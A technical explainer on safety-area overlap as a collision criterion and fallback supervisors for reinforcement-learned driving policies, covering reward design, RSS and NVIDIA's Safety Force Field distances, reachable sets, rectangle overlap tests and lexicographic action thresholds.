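# Safety-area overlap as a collision criterion, and fallback supervisors for learned driving policies

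## Counting an overlap of safety areas as a collision

An automated vehicle needs a rule for choosing its next action, such as keeping its speed, slowing down or stopping. Engineers can write the rule by hand, or a computer program can find one by trial and error in simulated traffic. The second method produces a learned policy, which maps the observed traffic situation to an action. Learned policies can handle traffic that is hard to put into rules, but they make mistakes, and engineers can't predict when the next one will happen by inspecting the trained neural network. One proposed safeguard draws a protective area around every road user and counts any contact between two such areas as a collision. A separate safety system takes over the vehicle as soon as the areas touch.

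The ego vehicle is the car whose decisions are under discussion. Suppose it uses a learned policy and is nearing a crossroads as a second car approaches on the crossing road. The ego vehicle can measure the second car's distance and speed, but not whether its driver intends to give way, push through, or slow down without stopping. Each car has a footprint, the ground it physically occupies, say 4 m by 2 m. The footprint and a surrounding margin that other road users' areas must not enter make up the car's safety-critical area. An overlap occurs when two of these areas share ground at the same time, and a crash occurs when two footprints touch. Because each area contains its car's footprint, every crash involves an overlap, but areas can also overlap without the cars touching.

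A supervisor is a separate safety system that checks the policy and can replace its action. When the supervisor detects or predicts an overlap, it takes control (the handover) and carries out a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in lane. A vehicle that cannot continue its trip should end up in a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. The residual risk is the crash risk that remains with the supervisor in place.

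In the closing remarks of *Learning Negotiating Behavior Between Cars in Intersections using Deep Q-Learning*, Tram, Jansson and colleagues (2018) suggest combining a safety-area collision criterion with a fallback supervisor. The policy they had trained for this kind of crossing still collided occasionally. Their paper counts any overlap of two areas as a collision, and they point out that in a real car the area could be the safety-critical area instead of the bodywork. A higher safety system would intervene at the overlap, so that when the policy finds no good action "the safety of the vehicles can still be guaranteed". "Guaranteed" is too strong, because they had not built or tested that system. The suggestion is only a few sentences long and gives no size for the area.

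### What the policy learns

Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards. At each time step the program observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. In the crossing that Tram and colleagues simulated, the state consists mainly of the positions, speeds and accelerations of the ego vehicle and up to four other cars. There are six actions: keep the set speed, stop before the intersection, or keep a distance from one of the four cars. An ordinary controller turns the chosen action into acceleration. An episode is one attempt at the crossing and ends when the ego vehicle gets across, collides or runs out of time. Getting across earns up to 1 point, and the reward is smaller the longer it takes. A collision loses 2 points, running out of time loses 0.1, and jerky driving brings a small penalty at every step.

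The best action is often not the one with the best immediate reward, because braking now costs time and pays off only later. The program therefore learns an action value, Q, which is the expected sum of future rewards. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, use the standard definition, which written out is

Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here s is the state, a is the action taken now, r₀ is the reward at this step, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the later rewards. E is the average over everything that might happen if the vehicle takes a and then follows its policy. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count less.

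With Q in hand the policy is simple: in every state, take the action with the highest Q. The program does not know Q at the start, so it begins with a guess and corrects it after every step. The correction, as Li (2019), in *Autonomous Driving*, sets it out, is

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the state that followed, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracket measures how far the old estimate was from the reward that actually came plus the best value now in prospect. In deep Q-learning a neural network stores the estimates, since there are far too many traffic situations to list in a table.

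### Why training leaves some crashes

Q is a single number that combines safety with punctuality and comfort. For turning at an intersection, *Addressing Inherent Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Pollok and Knoll, 2019) uses rewards of 100 for completing the turn, −1,000 for a collision, and −5 for every step of 0.2 seconds. An ego vehicle might have a choice between going now, with probability p of a collision, and waiting four steps to go with no risk. Ignoring discounting, waiting loses 20 points. Going now loses 1,100p points on average, because a collision forfeits the 100 as well as incurring the −1,000. Going now therefore has the higher Q whenever p is below about 1.8%, so a perfectly trained policy would accept a chance of collision of up to one in 55 to save 0.8 seconds.

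A penalty ten times as large would lower the threshold only to about 0.2%. Designers also can't raise penalties without limit. Tram and colleagues kept their rewards small because large ones produce large Q values and unstable training. Bernhard and colleagues instead learn the whole distribution of returns and choose actions by its worst outcomes rather than its average, which made their simulated vehicle safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) is more sceptical of changing the objective, because rare catastrophes may have little effect on the expected return over many trials. A modified objective may suit a robot that can tolerate a few failures, but not a system where a single failure is unacceptable.

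Better rewards would not solve every problem. Hoel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. One is chance in the traffic, such as whether a car is about to emerge from behind a building, which more data cannot remove. The other comes from gaps in training. If a policy has trained only on normal driving, its Q values are guesses when it encounters a speeding driver or the scene of an accident. Bernhard and colleagues add that a small percentage of collisions frequently remains even when the simulated traffic follows fixed rules, which they attribute to insufficient exploration during training and imperfect fitting of the network.

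The best version of the 2018 crossing policy, which had a memory of recent observations, collided in 0.85% of episodes, or about one in 118. A version without memory collided in 1.75%. The abstract reports that the policy avoids collisions 98% of the time, but 98% is the success rate, which also counts running out of time as a failure. The policy therefore collided less often than the abstract suggests, though still far too often for use on a public road.

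### Three uses of an overlap

An overlap of safety areas can be penalized in training, counted in evaluation, or used to trigger a fallback on the road. Papers on learned driving use the word "collision" for all three, which makes their figures easy to misread.

In training, the overlap is penalised so that the policy learns to avoid it. *Learning When to Drive in Intersections* (Tram, Batkovic and colleagues, 2019) ends the episode with a reward of −1 as soon as the ego vehicle's frame (its body or a safety boundary around it) overlaps another road user's. Other designs penalise an early warning without drawing areas. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the same −1 for a collision and for a time-to-collision (the time left before contact if nobody changes course or speed) that is under 3 seconds and still falling. *Navigation In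 Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deshpande, Vaufreydaz and Spalanzani, 2021) deducts 4 points for a collision and ends the episode, but if a pedestrian crosses within a distance that depends on the vehicle's speed, it applies a separate penalty and the episode continues.

If every overlap ends the episode, the policy never experiences the seconds that follow one, so it learns to avoid overlaps but not how to get out of them. Its Q values beyond that point are untrained, which is a fair reason for a fallback supervisor to be driving by then. Designers must also use judgement to set the size of the penalty. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes penalties set by hand, some of them graded by impact speed or by who was hit. According to the review, neither ISO 26262 nor SOTIF, two safety standards for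 road vehicles, defines safety in a way that a designer could turn into a reward.

In evaluation, the number of overlaps counted as collisions depends on the threshold the tester sets. SUMO, a traffic simulator common in this research, by default registers a collision when the gap between two vehicles on the same stretch of road falls below 2.5 m, according to the *Safety* page of its documentation. A car 2 m behind another therefore counts as having collided with it. The default exists to expose faults in the simulator's car-following model, which should never let the gap get so small. One setting restricts the count to physical contact, and another adds a check for overlapping vehicle shapes inside junctions. Li and Czarnecki ran 1,000 random episodes in SUMO for each of their three agents and report collision rates from 3.6% to 32.9% on the intersection where the agents had trained. Comparing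 those rates with the 0.85% of Tram and colleagues requires knowing what each simulation counted as a collision.

A low collision rate can also mislead. During training, the collision rate of Li and Czarnecki's weakest agent dipped for a while because, as videos showed, the agent had learned to stop abruptly in the middle of the road and wait for all the traffic to clear.

On the road, an overlap of safety areas triggers a handover from the learned policy to a fallback system. Tram and colleagues (2019) sketch a collision avoidance system that checks the current path and may accelerate or brake harder than the policy, which they limit to 5 m/s² for comfort. A policy failure would then correspond to an intervention rather than a crash. NVIDIA's *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* describes a predictive version, in which the vehicle continually calculates the region of space and time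 that its safety procedure, such as braking, would occupy. It applies the procedure just before that region meets an obstacle.

When the 2019 policy had to pass two crossing points in a row, it succeeded in 95.2% of runs, and about 76% of its failures were collisions, or 3.6% of all runs. That would be an appalling crash rate, but if each overlap is treated as a handover, the supervisor steps in about once in 27 runs, which is a nuisance but conceivably tolerable, provided that the fallback works every time. Larger safety areas would raise the same policy's figure, since every overlap of the smaller areas is also an overlap of the larger ones.

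To compare the three meanings, suppose a policy makes 1,000 crossings. The safety areas overlap in ten of them, and in one of those ten the cars would crash if nobody intervened.

| Use of the overlap | What a "collision rate" of 1% reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| End of episode in training | Ten episodes stopped early | Which of the ten would have become crashes |
| Event counted in evaluation | Ten overlaps, one of them a crash | Nothing, if the tester lets the runs continue and counts crashes separately |
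| Trigger for handover | Ten interventions by the supervisor | How many crashes the fallback prevented, failed to prevent or caused |

With a supervisor that acts only on an actual overlap, anywhere from zero to ten crossings could end in a crash. Careful studies therefore report interventions and crashes separately. Either number alone is easy to improve, because a supervisor can reduce crashes by braking too often or avoid unnecessary interventions by never acting. *SAFER* (Srouji, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) reports both for a system at Apple that corrects an operator's commands to a mobile robot, and found a lower crash rate and less emergency intervention than with several baselines. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise reports a significantly lower collision rate without more interventions than the benchmark safeguards.

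Interventions can also cause failures. In *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hartmann, Shiller and Azaria (2022) entered a simulated race with a conventional, non-learned controller programmed to put avoiding collisions above everything else. When another car entered its safety bound without hitting it, the team's car swerved away and spun off the track, which lost the team the race.

### The time between the overlap and the crash

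Counting an overlap of safety areas as a collision makes the criterion an earlier, milder event than a crash, which gives a second system time to intervene between the two. That time depends on the margin. Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s towards a car standing across its lane, with a margin of 2 m around each. The areas meet when the footprints are 4 m apart, 0.4 seconds before a crash at that speed. A supervisor that brakes at 5 m/s² from that instant needs 10 m to stop, so the ego vehicle still hits the other car at nearly 8 m/s. With margins of 5 m, the areas meet when the footprints are 10 m apart, and the vehicle just stops in time if the brakes respond without delay.

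An overlap also differs from a policy having no acceptable action, although the 2018 proposal mentions the two together. An acceptable action is one whose estimated risk or uncertainty is below a stated limit. Whether one exists depends on the policy's estimates, whereas an overlap depends on where the cars are. A policy may have an acceptable action right up to the moment of overlap, or have none while the road is still clear. In Hoel and colleagues' method, the vehicle switches to a predefined backup policy when the uncertainty of a decision exceeds a limit, whatever the distance to other traffic.

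Counting an overlap as a collision gives the safety guarantee that Tram and colleagues had in mind only if the area is large enough for the fallback manoeuvre to finish inside it, the supervisor detects the overlap or predicts it in time, and the fallback works in that situation.

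## Choosing the shape and size of the area

A car braking at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s, 40 m from 20 m/s and 90 m from 30 m/s, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A safety-critical area with room for that fallback manoeuvre must change with speed, or it will be too small on a main road or larger than necessary in a car park. Its size also depends on what the ego vehicle assumes the other driver will do during the manoeuvre. Engineers have defined the area as a fixed margin, a distance calculated from two cars' speeds, the space a car would sweep while braking, or every place another road user could reach.

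### Fixed margins

The racing controller of Hartmann and colleagues uses a fixed margin. Each car is 5 m long and 2 m wide, and its rectangular safety area extends 1.5 m (0.3 of the length) beyond the front and rear and 1 m (0.5 of the width) beyond each side, so the area measures 8 m by 4 m. When two areas touch, the bodies are 3 m apart nose to tail or 2 m apart side by side, but the paper gives these distances as 6 m and 4 m. The larger figures probably include both the front and the rear margin of each car, although only one of them lies between the two cars. Anyone copying the design has to choose between the fractions and the stated distances, which are twice what the fractions imply.

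The controller tests for overlap along predicted paths up to 3 seconds ahead. It assumes that a rival will hold its present curve until it nears the edge of the track, then follow the edge as fast as it can. A candidate manoeuvre fails if the ego vehicle's area and a rival's area overlap at any instant. Two paths may therefore cross without any overlap if the cars reach the crossing point at different times. This same-instant condition is essential at a crossroads, where the paths always cross and safety depends on timing.

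A gap of 3 m is small at racing speed. The cars travel at about 80 m/s, need some 200 m to stop, and cover 3 m between plan updates. The gap is enough only because the cars move in the same direction at nearly the same speed, and because the controller relies mainly on prediction to avoid collisions. Six cars with this controller drove a total of 180 simulated laps, about 720 km, without a collision, which is encouraging, although all six were following the same rules.

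Fixed side margins can also be too wide for ordinary roads. Two cars, each 2 m wide and centred in neighbouring 4 m lanes, are 2 m apart when they pass. With side margins of 1 m their areas just touch, and with margins of 2 m they overlap every time. A usable area has to be narrow and long, with a length that depends on speed.

### A distance that grows with speed

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formulas for safe distances and for what a driver must do when a distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye. For one car following another, they ask what would happen if the front car suddenly braked hard while the rear car accelerated until its driver or computer reacted, and then braked only moderately. The smallest gap that avoids a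 crash is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. The symbols are:

- d is the gap between the front of the rear car and the back of the front car.
- v is the rear car's speed and u the front car's speed.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b is the least it will brake afterwards.
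- B is the most the front car will brake.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 s, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² in that time, and the cars brake at 4 m/s² (rear) and 8 m/s² (front). The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 m before reacting and has reached 21 m/s, from which it needs 55.1 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe gap is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m. Changing one assumption at a time gives these distances:

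| Assumption changed | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 s | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 22.0 m |
| Front car brakes at 6 m/s² at most, instead of 8 | 32.0 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 65.4 m |

A modest change in b, the rear car's assumed braking, has the largest effect on the gap, but if b is set at 6 m/s², the supervisor has to brake that hard whenever it intervenes. B is the assumed maximum braking of the car ahead, which the ego vehicle can't measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a very large B would cover nearly every case but make driving extremely defensive. Longer gaps also reduce the number of cars a lane can carry. With 5 m cars all travelling at 20 m/s, a gap of 40.4 m allows about 1,590 cars an hour in a lane, while a gap of 65.4 m allows about 1,020. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators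 to settle the values, since each one amounts to a decision about what one driver may expect of another.

The values need not be constant. *VLM-CASE* (2026) limits the ego vehicle's assumed braking to what the road surface allows, which is the friction coefficient times gravity. At a friction coefficient of 0.3 that is about 2.9 m/s², and the gap in the example grows from 40 m to 60 m if the front car's assumed braking stays at 8 m/s². (The front car could not brake so hard on the same surface, so this errs on the side of caution.) The method also adds a margin for poor visibility,

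(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α

where o measures how well the vehicle can see ahead, from 0 to 1, d₀ and τ set the largest margin at a given speed, and α is at most 1. With α = ½, losing a quarter of the visibility already adds half of the largest margin. Fog doesn't lengthen the braking distance, but it makes the position of the hazard less certain.

RSS calculates the sideways distance in a similar way. Both cars may accelerate towards each other during the response time and must then brake to zero sideways speed, with a small distance to spare. If the sideways acceleration is at most 0.5 m/s² and the sideways braking at least 1 m/s², two cars driving straight need only about 0.2 m plus the spare distance. If one is drifting towards the other at 1 m/s, they need 1.4 m plus the spare distance. In steady driving, the resulting area is tens of metres long but less than a metre wider than the car, so cars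 can pass in neighbouring lanes without triggering the criterion.

A situation is dangerous in RSS only if the longitudinal and lateral distances are both too short. Cars side by side are too close longitudinally, and a car directly behind another is too close laterally, but neither situation is dangerous as long as the other distance is safe. The safe distances depend on the speeds of both cars, so a single outline drawn around the ego vehicle can't represent them exactly. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) describes the envelopes it draws as a simplification of the true checks. A supervisor that uses RSS has to check every neighbouring car separately and apply the strictest of the resulting limits.

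For oncoming cars, the two stopping distances add up. With the figures above and braking of 4 m/s² by both, two cars approaching each other at 20 m/s need about 131 m. At a crossroads, the cars don't share the same longitudinal and lateral directions, so Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* uses different rules. The car without priority must be able to stop before it enters the other's path. If it can no longer do so and is ahead, the distance is still safe as long as the car with priority can stop behind it. The situation is also safe if the interval between the earliest and latest times at which one car could reach the crossing point doesn't overlap with the other car's interval.

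### The space swept by a braking procedure

NVIDIA's Safety Force Field uses the same method for following, meeting and crossing, rather than a separate formula for each. Every road user has a safety procedure, such as braking to a stop while staying in the lane. The procedure sets a minimum braking rate, and a second schedule gives the hardest braking physically possible. A car's claimed set contains every place it could be at each moment until it stops, if its braking stays between these two limits. Two claimed sets overlap if they include the same ground at the same moment, so a claimed set is a safety-critical area with time as an extra dimension.

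If the rear car needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² and the front car can stop in 25 m, their claimed sets touch when the gap is 25 m. RSS requires 40.4 m, and the extra 15.4 m comes entirely from the response time and the acceleration during it. For the same reason, two oncoming cars reach the critical point at 100 m instead of 131 m. NVIDIA leaves reaction time out of the basic rule and makes each manufacturer add its own allowance, arguing that a standard should govern when a car starts to brake, however slow its computer is. A supervisor that uses the 25 m without this allowance will therefore intervene too late.

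When claimed sets overlap, each party must apply its safety procedure or do something that reduces the overlap at least as well. The system decides which actions qualify by comparing the effect of each combination of steering and braking with that of the safety procedure. When one car follows another, this comparison means the front car need not brake, because braking would push its claimed set back into that of the car behind. Only the follower has to respond, though the front car must stay within the limit on hard braking. If a car cuts in too closely, it has to steer back but need not brake, while the car it cuts off has to brake and may steer away.

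When two cars meet at a crossroads and neither gives way, both usually have to brake hard, including the one with priority. The rule takes no account of traffic lights or signs, so the supervisor does not depend on systems that might misread them. This also means that a car can comply with the Safety Force Field while stopped in the middle of a junction, blocking other traffic, because standing still is always allowed. NVIDIA handles giving way in a separate layer.

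NVIDIA gives one case that separate lengthwise and sideways distances can't handle. In a traffic jam, a car changing lanes has to push in diagonally at walking pace, and for a while neither its lengthwise nor its sideways distance from the car behind is safe. RSS, which requires at least one of the two distances to be safe, would classify this as dangerous. Claimed sets allow it because both cars can stop before they touch at that speed. However, checking all directions together needs more computing power than checking them one at a time, according to Ng in *DRIVE Labs*.

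The claimed sets must also allow for measurement error. NVIDIA calculates them using the worst-case value in each confidence interval, assuming that each obstacle is at the nearest position and approaching at the highest speed within those intervals. Poor sensors therefore enlarge the area, as high speed does. The system also assumes that an unseen road user is moving at a reasonable speed behind any blind corner.

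### What Mobileye and NVIDIA promise

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues and NVIDIA reach the same main result, that no two road users collide if all of them follow the rules. In the RSS proof, the gap between two cars must shrink to the safe distance before the rear car can hit the front car. At that moment the rear car starts the response for which the distance was calculated, so a gap remains until the situation is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument applies the next time the gap becomes too short. In the Safety Force Field, a claimed set does not grow while its owner carries out the safety procedure, so if both parties start the procedure before their sets overlap, the sets can't overlap afterwards.

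Some drivers in real traffic don't know either rule, and neither company claims that its car will avoid every crash. A car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if the car ahead brakes and the car behind accelerates. Both companies instead promise that their car won't be to blame. Mobileye's guide says that a car using RSS will never cause an accident, but this is partly a matter of definition. The guide assigns responsibility to whoever failed to make the proper response, so a car that always makes it can't be responsible, even in a crash that kills its passengers. NVIDIA claims that its car does not contribute to an unsafe situation.

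Both results depend on a front car braking no harder than the assumed limit and on oncoming and crossing drivers braking when the rules require it. They also depend on the ego vehicle perceiving the others correctly. Ng states that the Safety Force Field proof holds only while perception and vehicle control stay within their design margins.

RSS and NVIDIA differ on how to respond to a driver who breaks the rules. RSS adds a duty to take evasive action if the ego vehicle can do so without causing another accident. To determine whether it can, RSS assumes that the offender will keep accelerating at its current rate or, if it is braking, keep braking at its current rate until it stops. NVIDIA is warier of evasive manoeuvres that do worse than the safety procedure, since they may fail or affect a third car. NVIDIA's caution suits a simple supervisor better, because the supervisor's fallback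 may be limited to braking in lane.

### Every place another road user could reach

A more cautious designer can stop assuming that other road users will behave properly and rely only on the limits of physics. The forward reachable set of a road user contains every position and speed it could have at a given future moment. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) calculates this set step by step, starting from the present position and speed, applying every acceleration the driver might choose, and repeating from every resulting state. Expanding the set's positions to include the size of the vehicle gives the area to avoid.

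Such sets grow quickly. If a car approaches a crossroads at 10 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², its centre could be anywhere along a stretch of 5.5 m after 1 second, even without steering. After 2 seconds the stretch is nearly 20 m long, since the car may have stopped after 6 m or travelled 26 m, and after 3 seconds it is 37 m long. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere in a circle of 28 m² after 1 second and 254 m² after 3 seconds. If the ego vehicle has to keep out of all these places, it may never get across a busy junction.

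Yang and colleagues shrink the sets by learning how each driver tends to behave. The ego vehicle records another car's accelerations and fits the smallest ellipse that encloses them, starting from an initial guess and enlarging it whenever an observed acceleration falls outside. If the crossing car has so far braked at no more than 2 m/s² and accelerated at no more than 1 m/s², its stretch after 2 seconds is 6 m instead of nearly 20 m. In simulations and hardware tests, the method made driving more efficient and comfortable while maintaining safety. But the smaller set covers only behaviour within the ellipse, and a driver who has been gentle so far can still brake hard. The method keeps the worst-case guarantee only if the initial guess already includes the worst accelerations, in which case the set is no smaller than before.

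In *SanDRA*, Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025) use reachable sets to check driving decisions proposed by a large language model. They forbid every state in which the ego vehicle would occupy the same ground as another road user at the same time step, then calculate which states the ego vehicle can still reach while obeying traffic rules. They point out that the strength of the guarantee depends on the predictions of what others will do. They tested with a single most likely prediction for each road user and with a set of possible ones. An overlap test against a single prediction is fast and permissive, but it gives no guarantee if a driver does something else.

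Reachability analysis also takes heavy computation and needs strict assumptions and approximations even in simple scenes, according to *Model Predictive Instantaneous Safety Metric for Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems* (Weng, Rao and colleagues, 2020). The paper's alternative, MPrISM, models the next second as a two-player game in which the other road user does all it can to cause a crash and the ego vehicle does all it can to avoid one by braking, accelerating or steering. If they still collide, the metric is the time until the collision. MPrISM solves this game separately for each nearby road user, assuming that at most one is uncooperative and the rest will help to avoid a crash. With five road users nearby, the program handled more than 20 traffic scenes a second on eight parallel processes.

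MPrISM is less cautious than its assumption of a worst-case opponent suggests. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop but covers only 16 m in the first second. If a stationary car is 20 m ahead and there is no room to steer around it, a crash is certain, but MPrISM still rates the situation as safe because the crash would happen after its one-second horizon.

### Circles, rectangles and the overlap test

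To make its calculation fast, MPrISM ignores the shape of the vehicles and counts a collision whenever their centres come within a set distance of each other. This is equivalent to drawing a circle round each car and checking whether the circles overlap. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (Yan, Feng and colleagues, 2024) shows the problem with this simplification. It compares MPrISM with two other warning measures on 5,050 simulated trips along a three-lane highway, 50 of which ended in a crash. Because the recordings show how every other car moved, the researchers could calculate when it became too late for any manoeuvre by the ego vehicle to prevent the crash. A good measure sounds an alarm by then and stays silent on trips without a crash.

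On one trip, the ego vehicle overtook a car in the next lane without incident, but MPrISM predicted a collision within 0.6 seconds. The prediction was based on the worst-case assumption that the other car would steer across. At the end of that manoeuvre, the circles representing the cars overlapped but the cars' real rectangles did not, so both the assumption and the circular shape caused the false alarm. On another trip, both cars moved into the same lane and crashed. MPrISM missed the crash because the circles did not overlap in its prediction, although the rectangles did.

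No circle can avoid both missed crashes and false alarms. The cars in the study are 5 m long and 2 m wide, and the limit on the distance between centres was 4 m. Two cars nose to tail with their centres 4.5 m apart overlap by half a metre, but their circles don't touch. Two cars side by side with their centres 3.9 m apart have 1.9 m between them, but their circles overlap. Catching every crash would require a limit of 5.4 m, the length of the car's diagonal, which would set off an alarm for every car passing in a neighbouring lane 4 m wide.

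Several small circles follow the outline better. For their reference calculation, Yan and colleagues cover each car with three circles in a row, which together measure 6.1 m by 2.6 m. Testing the rectangle itself is not much harder. In *Towards a Quantitative "Safety" Metric for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tejada and Legius derive the test from the separating axis theorem, which says that two convex shapes do not overlap if they cast separate shadows on some line. For two rectangles, it is enough to try four lines, parallel to the length and width of each.

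Let the first rectangle have length L and width W, the second L′ and W′, and let ψ be the angle between their headings. Let p and q be the distances between the two centres, measured along and across the first rectangle's heading, and p′ and q′ the same distances measured along and across the second's. The rectangles are separate if at least one of these conditions holds, and they touch or overlap if none does:

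- p > ½(L + L′|cos ψ| + W′|sin ψ|)
- q > ½(W + L′|sin ψ| + W′|cos ψ|)
- p′ > ½(L′ + L|cos ψ| + W|sin ψ|)
- q′ > ½(W′ + L|sin ψ| + W|cos ψ|)

For safety-critical areas, L and W include the margins. A car of 4 m by 2 m with a 2 m margin on every side has an area of 8 m by 6 m. If two such cars meet at right angles, every right-hand side equals 7 m, so the areas overlap when the centres are at most 7 m apart in both directions. For the racing cars, which have areas of 8 m by 4 m and run parallel, the first condition becomes p > 8 m. Each car is 5 m long, so the gap between the bodies at that limit is 3 m, which matches the fractions in the racing paper but not its printed distance.

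Tejada and Legius also give a simpler version without the angle. It replaces the two terms that contain ψ with the other rectangle's diagonal, which is the largest value their sum can have. For areas of 8 m by 6 m, the diagonal is 10 m. The simplified test then starts reporting an overlap at 8 m instead of 7 m for cars at right angles, and at 8 m instead of 6 m for parallel cars side by side. It detects every real overlap but also reports some that don't exist, so collision probabilities calculated from it are too high. There is little reason to use it in a supervisor, since the exact test needs only a few more multiplications.

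### Late triggers and constant ones

An area that is too small triggers the supervisor too late for the fallback to finish, and one that is too large triggers it in ordinary traffic. Yan and colleagues measured this trade-off by running MPrISM with limits of 2, 3 and 4 m between centres. Larger limits caught more of the dangerous moments (higher recall), but a smaller share of the alarms were justified (lower precision). MPrISM had the highest recall of the three measures compared. The PEGASUS Criticality Metric, which assumes that other cars keep their speed and heading, raised fewer false alarms but failed to react in time when a car cut in sharply.

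The evidence comes mostly from simulation, and the study includes only one real crash, at a roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. MPrISM gave a warning 0.7 seconds before that crash became unavoidable, and the PEGASUS metric gave one 0.5 seconds before. Plain time-to-collision, which is calculated only for a car ahead in the same lane, did not detect the danger in time.

Yan and colleagues consider recall more important than precision for a safety guard on a self-driving car. That is reasonable for a warning system, but a supervisor that takes control brakes at every false alarm, with traffic behind the car. Dangerous moments are so rare that nearly all the alarms from a seemingly good detector can be false. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and the supervisor reacts to 99% of the dangerous moments and 1% of the safe ones, only about one intervention in 100 is justified.

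Designers can make some improvements without a trade-off. Replacing a circle with an exact rectangle eliminates both the circle's false alarms and its failures to detect crashes. A faster response shortens the area without any new assumption about other drivers. In the RSS example, cutting the response time from 0.5 to 0.25 seconds reduces the safe gap from 40.4 m to 32.6 m. Better brakes and sensors help in the same way. After that, designers can shrink the area only by assuming better behaviour from other drivers, such as gentler braking ahead or a neighbour who stays in lane, and the guarantee no longer covers drivers who don't behave as assumed.

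## Deciding that the policy has no acceptable action

A supervisor can take over before safety areas overlap if the policy's own estimates show that every available action is too dangerous. This requires a limit on risk or uncertainty and a rule for when no action meets it. Several published methods have such a limit but still return an action when none meets it, so a supervisor would receive no signal to take over.

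### Ranking the objectives

Thresholded lexicographic Q-learning keeps objectives such as safety and punctuality separate rather than summing them. The designer ranks the objectives, and the program learns an action value Q for each. The ranking is "lexicographic" because a lower objective affects the choice only among actions that are acceptable under the higher ones, just as the second letter of a word affects its place in a dictionary only among words with the same first letter. Zoltán Gábor, Zsolt Kalmár and Csaba Szepesvári proposed the method in 1998, and Li and Czarnecki adapted it to deep Q-learning for city driving twenty years later.

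Their simulated car has seven actions that set its acceleration and two that change lane. At every step it narrows down the nine actions in four stages:

1. A hand-written rule removes lane changes inside an intersection or into a lane that doesn't exist.
2. The safety objective keeps the remaining actions whose safety value passes a limit.
3. The traffic-rule objective keeps those that also pass a limit for giving way and for being in the correct lane.
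4. A hand-written rule for comfort and speed chooses from what is left. It prefers to accelerate up to the speed limit but avoids extreme actions and lane changes.

If stage 2 rejects accelerating, stage 4 cannot restore it, however much time it would save. The stages exchange only lists of actions, so a designer can mix learned and hand-written stages. In training, the only change to the Q update is that the maximum over next actions covers only the actions that the higher objectives accept. Otherwise the traffic-rule values would be based on future actions that the safety stage will forbid.

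### Absolute and relative limits

Suppose that a crash earns −1 and ends the episode, everything else earns 0, and there is no discounting. An action's safety value is then minus its crash probability. In a tight spot, a policy might have these four actions:

| Action | Estimated crash probability | Absolute limit: at most 0.01 | Relative limit: within 0.1 of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0.30 | Rejected | Accepted |
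| Brake gently | 0.35 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Keep speed | 0.45 | Rejected | Rejected |
| Accelerate | 0.60 | Rejected | Rejected |

None of the four actions passes the absolute limit, which is the signal a supervisor needs. Two pass the relative limit, which can never rule out all four because the best action always passes. Under the next objective, the policy may then choose gentle braking because it is more comfortable, although this raises the crash risk from 30% to 35%.

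An absolute limit produces a signal only if the program responds when no action reaches the limit. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which deals with agents that follow explicit norms, describes the usual procedure. The program collects the actions that reach the limit. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest value and moves on to the next objective. A designer who wants a handover has to add it where the program finds no such actions. The problem is even harder to see in the 1998 version, which replaces each Q with the smaller of Q and the limit, then picks the highest result. All actions that reach the limit tie for first place, and if none does, the program picks the one with the highest Q without checking whether any action was acceptable.

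Li and Czarnecki had good reasons to give up the absolute limit. They point out that it can produce arbitrarily bad policies, even when some policy would meet the limit everywhere. Cutting off the values during training also makes the method very sensitive to neural network errors. The error must stay below (1 − 1/γ)τ to avoid an extra bias, where τ is the limit and γ the discount factor. With τ = −0.2, this bound is about 0.01 for γ = 0.95 and 0.002 for γ = 0.99. They found learned Q values to be very inaccurate in practice. A relative limit is less sensitive to error, because an error that shifts all the values equally doesn't change which actions pass.

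For a supervisor, however, the level of risk is what matters. A designer can avoid the training problem by learning the ordinary values and applying an absolute limit only when choosing an action. The relative limit also gives a weak guarantee. It bounds the total loss, compared with the best policy, at the limit divided by 1 − γ. With a limit of 0.2 and γ = 0.95, this allows a loss of up to 4 when the penalty for a collision is 1.

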